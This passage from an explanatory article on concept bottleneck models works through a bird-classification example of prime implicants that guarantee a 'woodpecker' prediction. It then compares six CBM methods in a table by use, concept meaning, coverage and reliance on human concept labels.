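If the white belly and the missing crest stay fixed and the other two concepts take their worst values, the lead is 1.5 + 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.1, so the model still predicts "woodpecker". With only the white belly fixed, the lead could fall to −0.5, and with only the missing crest fixed, to −0.4. The white belly and the missing crest together are therefore a prime implicant. "Red head", which had the largest contribution in the original chart, isn't needed.

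Unlike a list of the top five contributions, this set can't leave out concepts that would reverse the decision. In the paper's experiments, it contained about half of the concepts the model had selected. The guarantee covers changes in the scores, so it still depends on each score measuring the concept it is named after.

### The methods compared

All six methods need class labels for training, but VH-CBM is the only one that depends on experts to label its concepts.

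| Method | Use | Meaning | Coverage | Human concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name | Met | Scores come from features CLIP detects, but names can be wrong | Helped by a sparse head | None |
| Mechanistic CBM | Met | Depends on GPT-4.1's labels; leakage remains | Good with about five contributing concepts | None |
| VH-CBM | Met | Improved by expert labels; leakage remains | Not addressed | 340 images in the experiments |
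| f-CBM | Met | Less leakage beyond the surrogate labels; errors in those labels remain | Not addressed | None, except in the bird experiment |
| CT-CBM | Met once the side channel is gone | Names and leakage remain a problem | Helped by very short lists | None |
| Hoeffding CBM | Met | Redundant concepts removed; CLIP's errors remain | Guaranteed by prime implicants | None |
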